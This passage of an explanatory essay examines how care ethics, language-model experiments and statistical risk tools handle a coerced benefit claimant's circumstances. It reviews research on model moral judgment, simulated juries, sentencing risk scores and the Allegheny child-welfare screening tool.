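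| Point | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Noticing the concern | A participant who linked visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say when asked about profiling by nationality. |
| Judging how much it matters | A dark-web investigator thought that exploitation overrides privacy. |
| Acting on it | A researcher wanted to spend time with the people a tool would affect, but had no money or mandate to do so. |
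| Building it into the system | A developer designed a vulnerability model for security agencies because the usual categories overlooked men. The agencies hardly used it. |

One of the systems, a chatbot for people who may be exploited, would suit Mara unusually well. Its designers assumed that "somebody might be using it with an abuser looking over their shoulder." It has no accounts and doesn't collect internet addresses. A button closes it quickly, and a conversation resets after two hours without activity. Because the chatbot doesn't keep past conversations, it can't follow up on what Mara said last week, but a record could put her in danger if her partner found it.

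Another team built a tool to screen workers for exploitation and considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers decided the photographs could do the workers too much harm. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out that a later reviewer may never learn of a decision like this, because it leaves nothing in the software to inspect. They recommend that developers record what they chose not to collect and why.

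Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on designers' accounts of their work but did not observe the systems in use or interview any survivors, so we don't know whether the quick-exit button has protected anyone. The study is better evidence about why concerns go unaddressed. Participants who acted on their concerns tended to have time, experience of more than one profession and a mandate that allowed them to refuse requests, none of which an ethics course alone would provide.

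### One room and two people who need it

If a refuge has one free room and both Mara and another woman need it tonight, an official could be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive towards both and still not know which of them to send. Tronto herself writes that care involves conflict, and that telling people to have these four qualities will not resolve it.

Pirni and colleagues try to fill the gap with two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They call these "orientative", meaning that the principles guide each decision without determining it. Vulnerability favours whichever woman is in more danger. Autonomy requires the official to ask what each woman wants, and one may say she would rather go to her sister's. But if Mara is in more danger and wants to stay at home, the principles conflict, and Pirni and colleagues do not rank them.

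Villegas-Galaviz and Martin cite a more definite principle from the business ethicists Burton and Dunn. It requires decision-makers to first make sure that the least advantaged people come to no harm, and then to favour those with whom they have a close relationship. The first half protects Mara from a penalty that would only get Dev his money sooner. It can't settle who gets the room, because whoever doesn't get it may come to harm. The second half is fine for a family but a serious problem in a public agency, because if neither Mara nor Dev would come to harm, a caseworker who had known Mara for three years could pay her before Dev, whom the caseworker knew only as a name on a list.

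Care ethicists can reply that paying attention to a particular person is different from favouring people you already know. The agency could offer every claimant a private conversation, including those whom no caseworker has met. This answers the charge of favouritism well, but it adopts a rule. At the refuge, the official could use care to find out how much danger each woman is in, and draw lots if it isn't clear who is in more danger. Care ethics needs help from other theories here, but someone also has to supply the weights for a utilitarian program or one with several duties.

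### When care becomes control

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, recalls E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". When a woman mentions on a video call that she feels unwell, an enormous apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and gives her medicine while she lies powerless. A benefits system designed to care for people could treat Mara in much the same way, detecting signs of abuse, redirecting her payments and calling the police without asking her. Her partner would then learn that she had talked.

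Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite the anthropologist Didier Fassin, who argues that compassion can justify control as well as care. In the case of the dark-web investigator, for example, concern for victims became a reason to collect as much data as possible. Tronto's fourth phase is the best safeguard because it makes the person's response part of the test of good care. The tool that screens workers applies this by asking them whether they want help to leave, instead of treating signs of exploitation found by a program as proof that they do.

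Engineers might hope to avoid paternalism by having a machine adopt the goals of the person it helps. Christian describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour and helps achieve them. Children of 18 months do something similar when they help an adult whose hands are full at a closed door. Christian sees this as part of caregiving, but notes that carers sometimes have to refuse requests.

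Coercion creates a different difficulty, because Mara's behaviour revealed her partner's goals rather than her own. A machine that watched her sign the false claim would infer that she wanted the money, and might fill in the next form for her. Training a chatbot on people's ratings wouldn't fix this. Christian compares the results of such training to whatever a focus group would approve of most, and a focus group wouldn't know that her partner was coercing her. To find out what Mara wants, somebody has to ask her when her partner can't hear.

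### Is it still care if a machine provides it?

Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, thinks machines can only simulate care. Her example is an agitated person with dementia who becomes calm when a robot detects the distress and responds with soothing sounds. The robot has worked as intended, but it would have made the same sounds whatever the reason for the distress. Kimani adds that nothing the patient does can move or trouble the robot the way it might move or trouble a nurse. She also cites research in which patients rated answers from AI as highly empathetic, but trusted the answers less after learning that AI had produced them.

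Some philosophers think the appearance of emotion may be enough. Pirni and colleagues, following Mark Coeckelbergh, suggest that a robot could learn to behave well by adjusting to people's approval and disapproval. This has the same weakness as Stenseke's training on praise and blame, because Mara is too frightened to complain.

Kimani's better argument doesn't depend on whether machines can feel. When staff rely on sensors, they may gradually stop looking for needs that the sensors can't detect. She gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers validated them mainly on lighter skin, and the devices overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, so a dangerous decline can go unseen. Similarly, if a program learned to flag abuse from mentions of violence, caseworkers might become less alert to abuse in the files it didn't flag. Mara wrote only about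 a bank card, so the program would miss her. People would then probably blame the caseworker, who was the nearest human, and not the designers who decided what the program would flag.

An agency could respond by keeping the interview and using the program alongside it. But Kimani notes that institutions often bring in care robots because they are short of staff, and an agency in that position will be tempted to cut the interviews.

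### Housing, wages and who pays for care

Care ethicists do address structural causes such as staff shortages. Kimani explains that Tronto distinguishes "small-p politics", the everyday work of caring for someone, from "Big-P Politics", the laws and economic arrangements that determine who does that work and how much society values it. Tronto's fifth phase of care belongs partly to Big-P Politics, so she would regard the shortage of flats that threatens Young's Sandy with homelessness as a failure of care.

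The practical tools rarely reach that far. The trauma-informed toolkit covers one organisation's service, and van Wynsberghe's method covers one technology and the work around it. Estrada and Birhane's team go further by asking whom a system serves and whether improving it only keeps a bad institution going. Their answers can be a good reason to stop building a system, but they don't show how a city could house Sandy.

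One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants described how an organisation can lower its own risk without helping anyone. If a company finds signs of forced labour at a supplier and switches to another, its problem is over, but the workers may be no better off. The agency could similarly waive Mara's penalty, call her at a safe number and close the file, while she stays with a violent man because the wait for a flat is two years.

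Mara's caseworker can't shorten the wait, but she could record, without names, each time a claimant stays in danger for lack of housing. The agency could then send the yearly total to the council that decides how many flats to build. Three hundred such cases would be evidence of a housing shortage that nobody could detect from Mara's file alone.

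## Do language models notice and weigh a person's circumstances?

Because a chatbot accepts Mara's story in her own words, researchers can test directly what a language model does with the details. Most of their experiments test weighing, by stating a circumstance plainly and checking whether the model's answer changes. Far fewer test noticing, by burying a circumstance among other details or leaving it out, then checking whether the model finds it or asks about it.

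### Adding a reason to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested weighing with dilemmas in which someone can do good only by breaking a moral rule. In one, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers kept the two possible actions the same and changed the description in one of three ways:

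- **Consequences:** killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotion:** the hostages' terrified screams come through on a recording.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are your own family.

Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas, though many have only one or two of the variations. They gave it to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each version 60 times, with changes to the wording of the question and the order of the options. The researchers then calculated

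shift = share of answers that break the rule with the added context − share that break it without

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers (25%) when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 (35%) when they are family. The shift is 10 percentage points. Most of the actual average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule.

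An average change of 10 points might mean that a model became slightly more willing to break the rule in every dilemma but still followed it each time, or that it completely reversed its decision in one dilemma out of ten and changed nothing in the rest. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were firm about most of the original dilemmas but often reversed their answers when the researchers added consequences or emotion. A reversal could spare someone in Mara's position a penalty, but a small change in probability usually would not.

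In their original answers, 19 of the 22 models chose to break the rule less than half the time on the typical dilemma. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the rules more firmly than older ones and reacted less to the added context, while newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, reacted more.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Their answers shifted by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. Most models responded more to consequences than to the other two, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships. The evidence for this difference in order is not very strong, because the survey was small, 86% of the respondents had a European cultural background, and they were told to go with their gut feeling.

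A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers as people did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o Mini gave the same kind of answer as survey respondents in 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched them in 35%, but its answers changed more like theirs when the researchers added consequences or emotion. An agency that tested a model only on simple false claims would therefore learn little about how it treats claims made under threat.

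These shifts are evidence that models respond to context, but it is less clear that they respond for good reasons. All three variations pushed towards breaking the rule, and the researchers did not test morally irrelevant additions for comparison. Some of the shift might come from the added length, since the versions with consequences or emotion averaged 10 to 12 words longer. Length can hardly explain the effect of relationships, because those versions were only about one word longer.

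The researchers also adjusted this sensitivity in a small Llama model. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the original dilemmas and their altered versions. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it answered made the added context affect its answers more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's scores on other tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need lower sensitivity than a personal assistant. But an agency that reduced a model's response to distress might also reduce its response to duress, since a frightened claimant's letter usually contains both.

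### The war crimes appeal

Legal experiments test a different kind of weighing, because the model must apply a law as well as judge a person. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

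Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students in the earlier experiment had responded the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they called it a formalist.

In their later study, they compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about an accident that hurt a passenger getting a lift from a friend, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. They varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened and whether the law was a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably. GPT-5 was correct every time. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that human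 judges reached inconsistent results on a question of this kind and sometimes made mistakes. He also suggested that the models' consistency may be a weakness, since law students apply the law rigidly too and few people would want them as judges.

A score of 100% on such a test means the model applied the governing law correctly. A judge who bent the law out of mercy for a badly injured passenger would lose marks, just as a careless judge would.

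Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the conflict on a much larger scale in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the law against fairness in the particular case, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the law.

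Requiring the models to give reasons made little difference, and so did giving them precedents. The result for precedents seems to conflict with the war crimes experiment. Perhaps a precedent matters when it settles what the law is, but adds little when the rule is already clear. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties made their decisions somewhat less rigid, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide. Even then, the models remained much more rigid than people.

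The models also varied less from one decision to the next, which is normally a virtue in an agency. If caseworkers disagree about whether a threat excuses a false claim, some threatened claimants will pay a penalty and others won't, depending on who handles the case. A consistent model would treat them all alike, but if it failed to account for the threat, it would penalise every one of them, and none could cite a more lenient decision in a similar case as a reason to review their own.

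### When a defendant explains herself

The most recent of these experiments, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026), used newer models and cases closer to Mara's. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. In one, a woman stabs her partner during a fight at home, and the evidence includes threatening text messages attributed to him. In her statement, she tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle.

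Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case both with and without the defendant's statement. They made 432,000 decisions in all. An expert had graded the possible verdicts from 0 to 15, where 0 meant not guilty, including cases where the juror accepted a defence such as duress. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | More lenient after the statement | Harsher | Unchanged |
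|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |

After the statement, the average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models, but no model's average moved by more than 0.6 on the 15-point scale.

The models may have considered the defendants' circumstances even in the 70% to 80% of decisions that stayed the same. In the stabbing case, the jurors knew about the threatening messages before the woman spoke, so a juror might have taken them into account the first time. Human jurors behave similarly. In a recent experiment that Wu cites, 66% to 75% of them kept their first opinion.

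Some of the changes would help a coerced defendant. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict from guilty to not guilty after a defendant charged with concealing a murder weapon explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. But a statement can also hurt the defendant, because jurors sometimes treated remorse as an admission of guilt or strong emotion as a sign of dishonesty. If Mara wrote "I'm sorry, I knew it was false, but he made me sign," a reader who doubted the threat would still have her admission that she knew the statement was false.

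Wu measured how emotional and how remorseful each statement was, but did not vary threats separately from everything else. The strongest and most consistent influence was whether the juror's politics suited the defendant's background, which raises questions of fairness. The models were also playing characters, and a harsh verdict from a model playing a conservative juror is poor evidence of the verdict it would give under an agency's instructions.

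In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models assigned a higher probability of guilt when the accuser had reported the offence sooner, while the timing hardly affected human jurors. People who are afraid often wait to report, so a model that judges this way might give less weight to a threat that Mara first mentioned a year later.

### Flexible in a dilemma, rigid in court

Models shifted towards breaking rules in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, but GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal. The difference in tasks helps explain these findings, because a legal case usually requires the model to put the rule first and a dilemma includes no such instruction. Katz and Zamir provide the best evidence for this explanation, since the same models stopped following the law when told to decide by justice.

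The added facts also differed in kind. The danger to hostages is a reason to kill the gang's leader, but a war criminal's attractive qualities are not evidence that he acted lawfully, so a model is often right to ignore them. The threat against Mara resembles the danger to the hostages because it explains why she signed. It may also matter legally, if the agency's rules include an exception for duress. A formalist model that knew about the threat should then apply that exception like any other rule. The experiments on sympathy therefore do not show that a model would reject her plea.

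The size of the shifts matters too. If a model penalises people like Mara in 80% of its answers and a sympathetic detail lowers this to 70%, the agency's most likely decision is still a penalty.

For an agency, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. A model told to "apply the regulations" might penalise Mara if the regulations don't mention threats, while one told to "do what is fair" might waive penalties that the law clearly requires. Writing the exception into the regulations and telling the model to apply it would be safer, but this works only if the model recognises that the exception might apply.

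### Thin children at the cat rescue visit

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models notice relevant circumstances, and their results are the best evidence so far that ordinary tests overstate this ability. They argue that people who write test cases usually pick out the relevant details for the model. Writers leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that points to the problem. In one published case, a couple short of money are expecting a baby, and the question itself mentions their finances by asking whether Esther should "succumb to the financial pressures" and have an abortion.

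Kilov and colleagues asked six models to list the morally relevant features of 12 published cases like this one. The models also divided 100 points among the features by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and suggested what further information would help. Human volunteers did the same. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases full of irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, and it has rained recently. The three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes with small holes, and they try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, but she tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. A model that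 discussed only the cat would miss the most important issue, the children's welfare. This time, 586 people compared the answers.

The researchers reported each model's performance as log-odds, which convert into the share of comparisons it would be expected to win against the human answers. On identifying relevant features, the results were:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
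| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A score of 50% would mean the judges liked the model's answers and the human answers equally. No model did significantly worse than people on the published cases, and none did significantly better on the new ones. The models showed a similar decline in judging the importance of features. Three beat people on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than people. In the second experiment, the models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people, so their weakness was mainly in finding and ranking the features that mattered.

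The human answers were better than average, however, because the researchers picked the best of several responses for each case. This makes the comparison harder for the models in both experiments. Differences in writing style may also have influenced the judges. Professional philosophers did no better than the other volunteers on the new cases, which could mean that noticing doesn't depend on philosophical training, or that the judges couldn't recognise it.

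Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. If so, part of the decline came from the loss of familiar material rather than from the buried details. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to write new cases and present each one with and without the clutter.

Several of the new cases involve hardship. Mohammed is a poor student who could avoid a $2.75 train fare by using an emergency exit. Marcus has two children and a partner with mounting medical bills, and a company offers him a job building facial recognition that governments could use against dissidents. But the published results combine all 12 cases, so readers cannot tell whether the models overlooked poverty more often than other features, or how they interpreted the features they did find. In Ethan's case, a model could notice the thin children and assume that their parents neglect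 them, when the family may be unable to afford more food.

Four models were better than people at identifying missing information in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a clear advantage in the second. This may not help Mara, because the researchers had directly asked every model what other information might be relevant. Someone who confesses to a false claim and asks whether it was wrong does not usually add that question. A model might list "whether anyone pressured her" when prompted, but still give an immediate verdict without the prompt.

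### Checking the reasoning against 23,000 criteria

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a larger test, checks models' reasoning against 23,018 criteria that 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes something a good answer should include or avoid. For Mara, a criterion might be that the answer considers whether she could safely have refused. The largest group of criteria, 39%, concerns identifying relevant considerations, so the test covers noticing as well as weighing.

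The researchers applied the criteria to the models' "thinking traces", the text that some models produce before their final answer. On average, the 14 models met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for logically combining them. (These averages come from the paper's table and differ from those in its text.) In a scenario about using AI for mental health support, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. The models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice.

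A model may fail a criterion even though it noticed the relevant consideration. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suggest that this is because smaller models write out more of their reasoning. For some commercial models, the visible reasoning trace is only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32.1% of the criteria for identifying considerations and Qwen3-235B, an open model, met 69.1%, but some of that difference may come from how much text each company reveals.

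A model that scores well on avoiding harm would not always help Mara either. If she asked before signing, with her partner in the next room, advice to sign and stay safe might count as illegal advice. Simply telling her never to sign a false form would avoid that problem but could get her beaten.

A separate set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within a theory the researchers specified. Average scores were 65.9% for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics. The researchers describe this as partiality towards particular theories and suggest that common training methods may be responsible. But the test measured how well the models followed instructions to use a theory, not which theory they would choose. Sauter and Schirmer's finding that most models usually keep to the rule is better evidence of a leaning. However, that finding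 covers only the models' verdicts, and a model could follow a rule because it expects the best results that way.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a model excuses Mara after reading about the threat. It may have connected the threat to her signature, or it may have reacted to the word "beat", which often appears in stories about innocent victims. In the second case, it might also excuse a woman who made a false claim that her partner knew nothing about, because the story said he beat her.

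Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which requires only good answers, from moral competence, which also requires the right reasons. They consider competence a better guide to what a model will do in new cases. According to UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, the researchers think people should establish whether a model has moral competence before relying on it for decisions such as allocating organ transplants.

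The experiments above mostly measure performance rather than competence. Sauter and Schirmer found that added context changes models' answers, but their results don't show which feature of the context a model used. *MOREBENCH* evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer, so it comes closer to measuring competence. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its decision. In his lecture, Posner counted this problem among the main obstacles to replacing human judges.

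Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests designed to confirm competence with adversarial tests designed to expose its absence. In Mara's case, a confirmatory test could add the threat and check that the model excuses her. An adversarial test could keep the word "beat" but move the threat to the day after she signed, or describe the threat without any violent words. A model is much more likely to be responding to coercion if it excuses her when the threat comes before she signs but not when it comes after, and still recognises the threat when the violent words are removed.

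No test of this kind can settle how much a circumstance ought to matter. Haas and colleagues count moral pluralism among the main difficulties, since people in different places use the same models but hold different moral views. The 132 people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey became 12.2 points more willing to break a rule for someone close to them. That result describes those people but doesn't establish how much closeness ought to matter, since a public official who broke a rule for her own relatives would be corrupt.

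### Testing for coercion directly

None of these experiments adds or removes abuse, poverty or coercion in a single case while keeping everything else the same. Sauter and Schirmer varied consequences, emotion and relationships. The legal researchers varied sympathy, which can include hardship but is much broader. Kilov and colleagues included poor people in their cases but didn't create versions with wealthier people for comparison. Wu's defendants often faced threats, but the threats were a fixed part of each case. Delphi came closer to such a test when it judged ignoring a call from parents more leniently if they had abandoned their child, but this was a single example from a much older system.

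The evidence on noticing also comes from older models than the evidence on weighing. Kilov and colleagues tested noticing in models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, while Wu tested weighing in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may well be better at finding buried details, but *MOREBENCH* is a reason not to assume so, because models' scores on it had almost no relationship to their scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

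Researchers could test this directly by giving a model four versions of Mara's message. The first would state the threat plainly, and the second would describe it indirectly among details about the kitchen and the weather. In the third, her partner would threaten her only after she had signed. The fourth would contain only her confession and her question, to see whether the model asked why she did it.

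Suppose the model excused Mara in 90% of its answers to the first version, 30% of its answers to the second and none of its answers to the third. It would be weighing the threat well when it knew about it. If it excused her equally often whenever it noticed the threat, it must have noticed the threat in only about a third of its answers to the second, indirect version, since 30% is a third of 90%. Instructing this model to ask why Mara signed might help her a great deal, while instructing it to be more compassionate would probably do little.

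## When does recording a person's hardship harm them or treat others unfairly?

Suppose an official asks Mara why she signed, and Mara describes the beatings. The agency now has a record of the abuse and could use it to cancel her penalty. But agencies also use records to predict what people will do next, and a fact that makes someone less blameworthy can also raise her predicted risk.

Say the agency has a program that estimates how likely each claimant is to make another false claim. Before Mara mentions the abuse, her estimate is 20%. Many such programs add up points on a scale called log-odds, and in this one a history of abuse adds 0.7. The new estimate works out as follows:

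1. A chance of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.
2. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, so they rise to about 0.5.
3. Odds of 0.5 mean a chance of 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.

If the agency investigates everyone above 30%, Mara has brought an investigation on herself by telling the truth. A judge assessing her blame would use the same fact to reduce her penalty.

The prediction may well be accurate, since a man who has forced Mara to sign one form could force her to sign another. The harm comes from how the agency uses it. If the agency uses the 33% prediction to help set the penalty, Mara pays more because her partner threatened her. She may be better off if the agency instead uses it to decide whom to phone at work with an offer of help.

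Legal scholars sometimes use the same kind of statistic to support leniency. *Trauma and Sentencing* starts from the finding that people who lacked guidance when young are more likely to commit crimes, and argues for lighter sentences for people who were physically or sexually abused as children.

Courts can also treat a terrible childhood as a sign of danger, even without a risk program. *Psychiatric History as a Factor in Sentencing* describes an American defendant, Mr. Lopez, who told the court about abuse, incest, poverty and homelessness in his youth. The government accepted his account but stressed his dangerousness, citing a doctor's assessment, the type of weapon he had possessed and an alleged confession to murder. Despite his account, the court sentenced him to 96 months, well above the guideline range of 37 to 46. The alleged confession may explain much of the increase, so the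 case is weak evidence that his childhood counted against him.

### Poverty in sentencing scores

Virginia began using a risk score in sentencing in 1994. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, counted at least 20 states whose courts used such scores in some or all cases. Two leading instruments, the LSI-R and COMPAS, both used the crime rate in the defendant's neighbourhood and raised the score if the defendant's parents had criminal records. The LSI-R also used dependence on social assistance, and COMPAS used school grades and whether relatives had been victims of crime.

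Missouri's scale ran from −8, the worst score, to 7. An unemployed defendant who had dropped out of high school scored three points lower than an employed graduate, while a previous prison term lowered the score by only one point. The seriousness of the current crime didn't affect the score.

Starr argues that this amounts to extra punishment for being poor and is almost certainly unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court has refused to let states justify unequal treatment of poor defendants with generalisations about the poor, even accurate ones. She adds that a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how a longer sentence would change what this defendant does, while the scores predict only whether the defendant will reoffend. A poor defendant may be likely to reoffend whatever the sentence.

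Defenders reply that judges already guess at risk, and that statistical predictions are better than guesses. Most of them also hope to keep people out of prison by identifying those who are unlikely to reoffend. Starr finds the evidence for better predictions weak, and she notes that designers could remove the items about poverty with little loss of accuracy.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research since then and still count the LSI-R among the most widely used instruments in the world. They conclude that risk scores have some predictive power. In the larger studies of sentencing instruments, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But researchers usually count rearrests or convictions as reoffending, and these depend partly on where the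 police look.

### The same poverty, read two ways

A score can also change how people interpret facts they already have. Starr asked 83 law students to sentence two men who had each stolen $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a married executive who had stolen from his own company over a long period, replacing the jewels with fakes. William was 21, unemployed and alcoholic, had recently lost his home with his parents, and grabbed the jewellery on impulse from an open case.

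Of the 43 students who saw only these facts, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. The other 40 also saw a score that rated Robert low-risk and William moderate-to-high risk. Of these, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. Every student knew that William was poor and had acted on impulse, so the score seems to have shifted their attention from blame to danger.

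*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, reports a similar reversal among 340 real judges. Each judge read about one drug offender, either a construction labourer who had left school early or a computer technician with a degree. Half the judges also received risk information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chances that a judge would choose jail or prison:

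| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Skeem and her colleagues suggest that judges at first treated poverty as a partial excuse, and that the risk information led them to treat it as a sign of future crime. The risk information was the same for both men, so this could happen without the program scoring poverty.

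Skeem and her colleagues deliberately chose a borderline case for their experiment, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk scores have at most modest effects on actual decisions. In the first randomised trial in a court, on pretrial release, judges followed the program's advice about 70% of the time but made no more or fewer mistakes about reoffending than judges without it. That result held for men and women and across racial groups. A small overall effect could still hide opposite effects on poor and rich defendants, as it would have in Skeem's experiment.

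### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate when someone phones to report possible neglect. The tool gives each family a score from 1 to 20. According to the county's human services department, it estimates the chance that a judge will remove the child from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, staff investigate by default, though supervisors can override this.

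The program uses records the county already holds, such as those from jails, juvenile probation and mental health services. A family that pays for a private therapist may not appear in them, while a poorer family with the same problem does. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites Virginia Eubanks's argument in *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes research on child-welfare tools that predict risk partly from how well a family cooperates with caseworkers. A mother who lets her partner answer every question could easily seem uncooperative.

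The county defends the tool by arguing that screeners did worse without it. Before its introduction, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This comparison assumes that the program measures risk correctly. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, its developers Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) accept that a program trained on removals might predict what institutions do instead of what happens to children, so they also checked its scores against outside evidence from hospital records. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times those of other reported children. The figure was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for the rest, so the score predicted danger less well for Black children.

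Evaluators have mostly studied race. Researchers led by Rittenhouse found that the gap between Black and White children in the investigation rate for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports a Stanford team's estimates that the gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The county changed other policies at the same time, so the team could not isolate the tool's effect.

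Critics reached less favourable conclusions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, which found that decisions based on the tool's scores alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced this bias by overriding the scores. According to *Incident 502*, the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents.

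The favourable and unfavourable findings are partly compatible, because the program could be more biased than the people who use it even if their decisions with it are fairer than those made before it was introduced. But a smaller racial gap doesn't answer Eubanks's complaint, which is about poverty. To answer it, evaluators would have to compare poor and richer families whose children were in equal danger.

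Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as part of the county's work and says staff can respond to a report with services or referrals as well as an investigation.

### Why deleting the item may not be enough

Vaithianathan and colleagues removed public-benefit records, such as those for food assistance, from the second version of the tool because the data had changed since they built the first version, not to protect poor families. The second version still uses records from jails, probation and mental health services. If poor families appear in those records more often, poverty can still raise scores even without a direct measure of it.

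In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claimants have suffered abuse, and each of them has a 33% chance of making another false claim. The other 900 each have a 20% chance. The agency deletes its record of who has suffered abuse but keeps its record of who has moved house recently, which includes 60 of the survivors and 90 of the others.

Among the 150 people who moved, 40% are survivors, so their average fraud risk is 0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 20%, or about 25%. Among the 850 who stayed, it is about 21%. A program that learns from these figures will give higher risk scores to people who moved, even if moving has no effect on fraud. Survivors who fled will still get higher scores because they were abused, and now the 90 people who moved but were never abused will get higher scores too.

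The outcome a program predicts can cause the same trouble. If judges remove poor children from their homes more readily than richer children in equal danger, a program trained on those removals will learn this disparity from whatever items remain.

Deletion can even hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a program that ignores gender may overestimate women's risk by treating them like men. An agency that deletes every mention of abuse also loses the information it needs to excuse Mara.

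### When sympathy becomes bias

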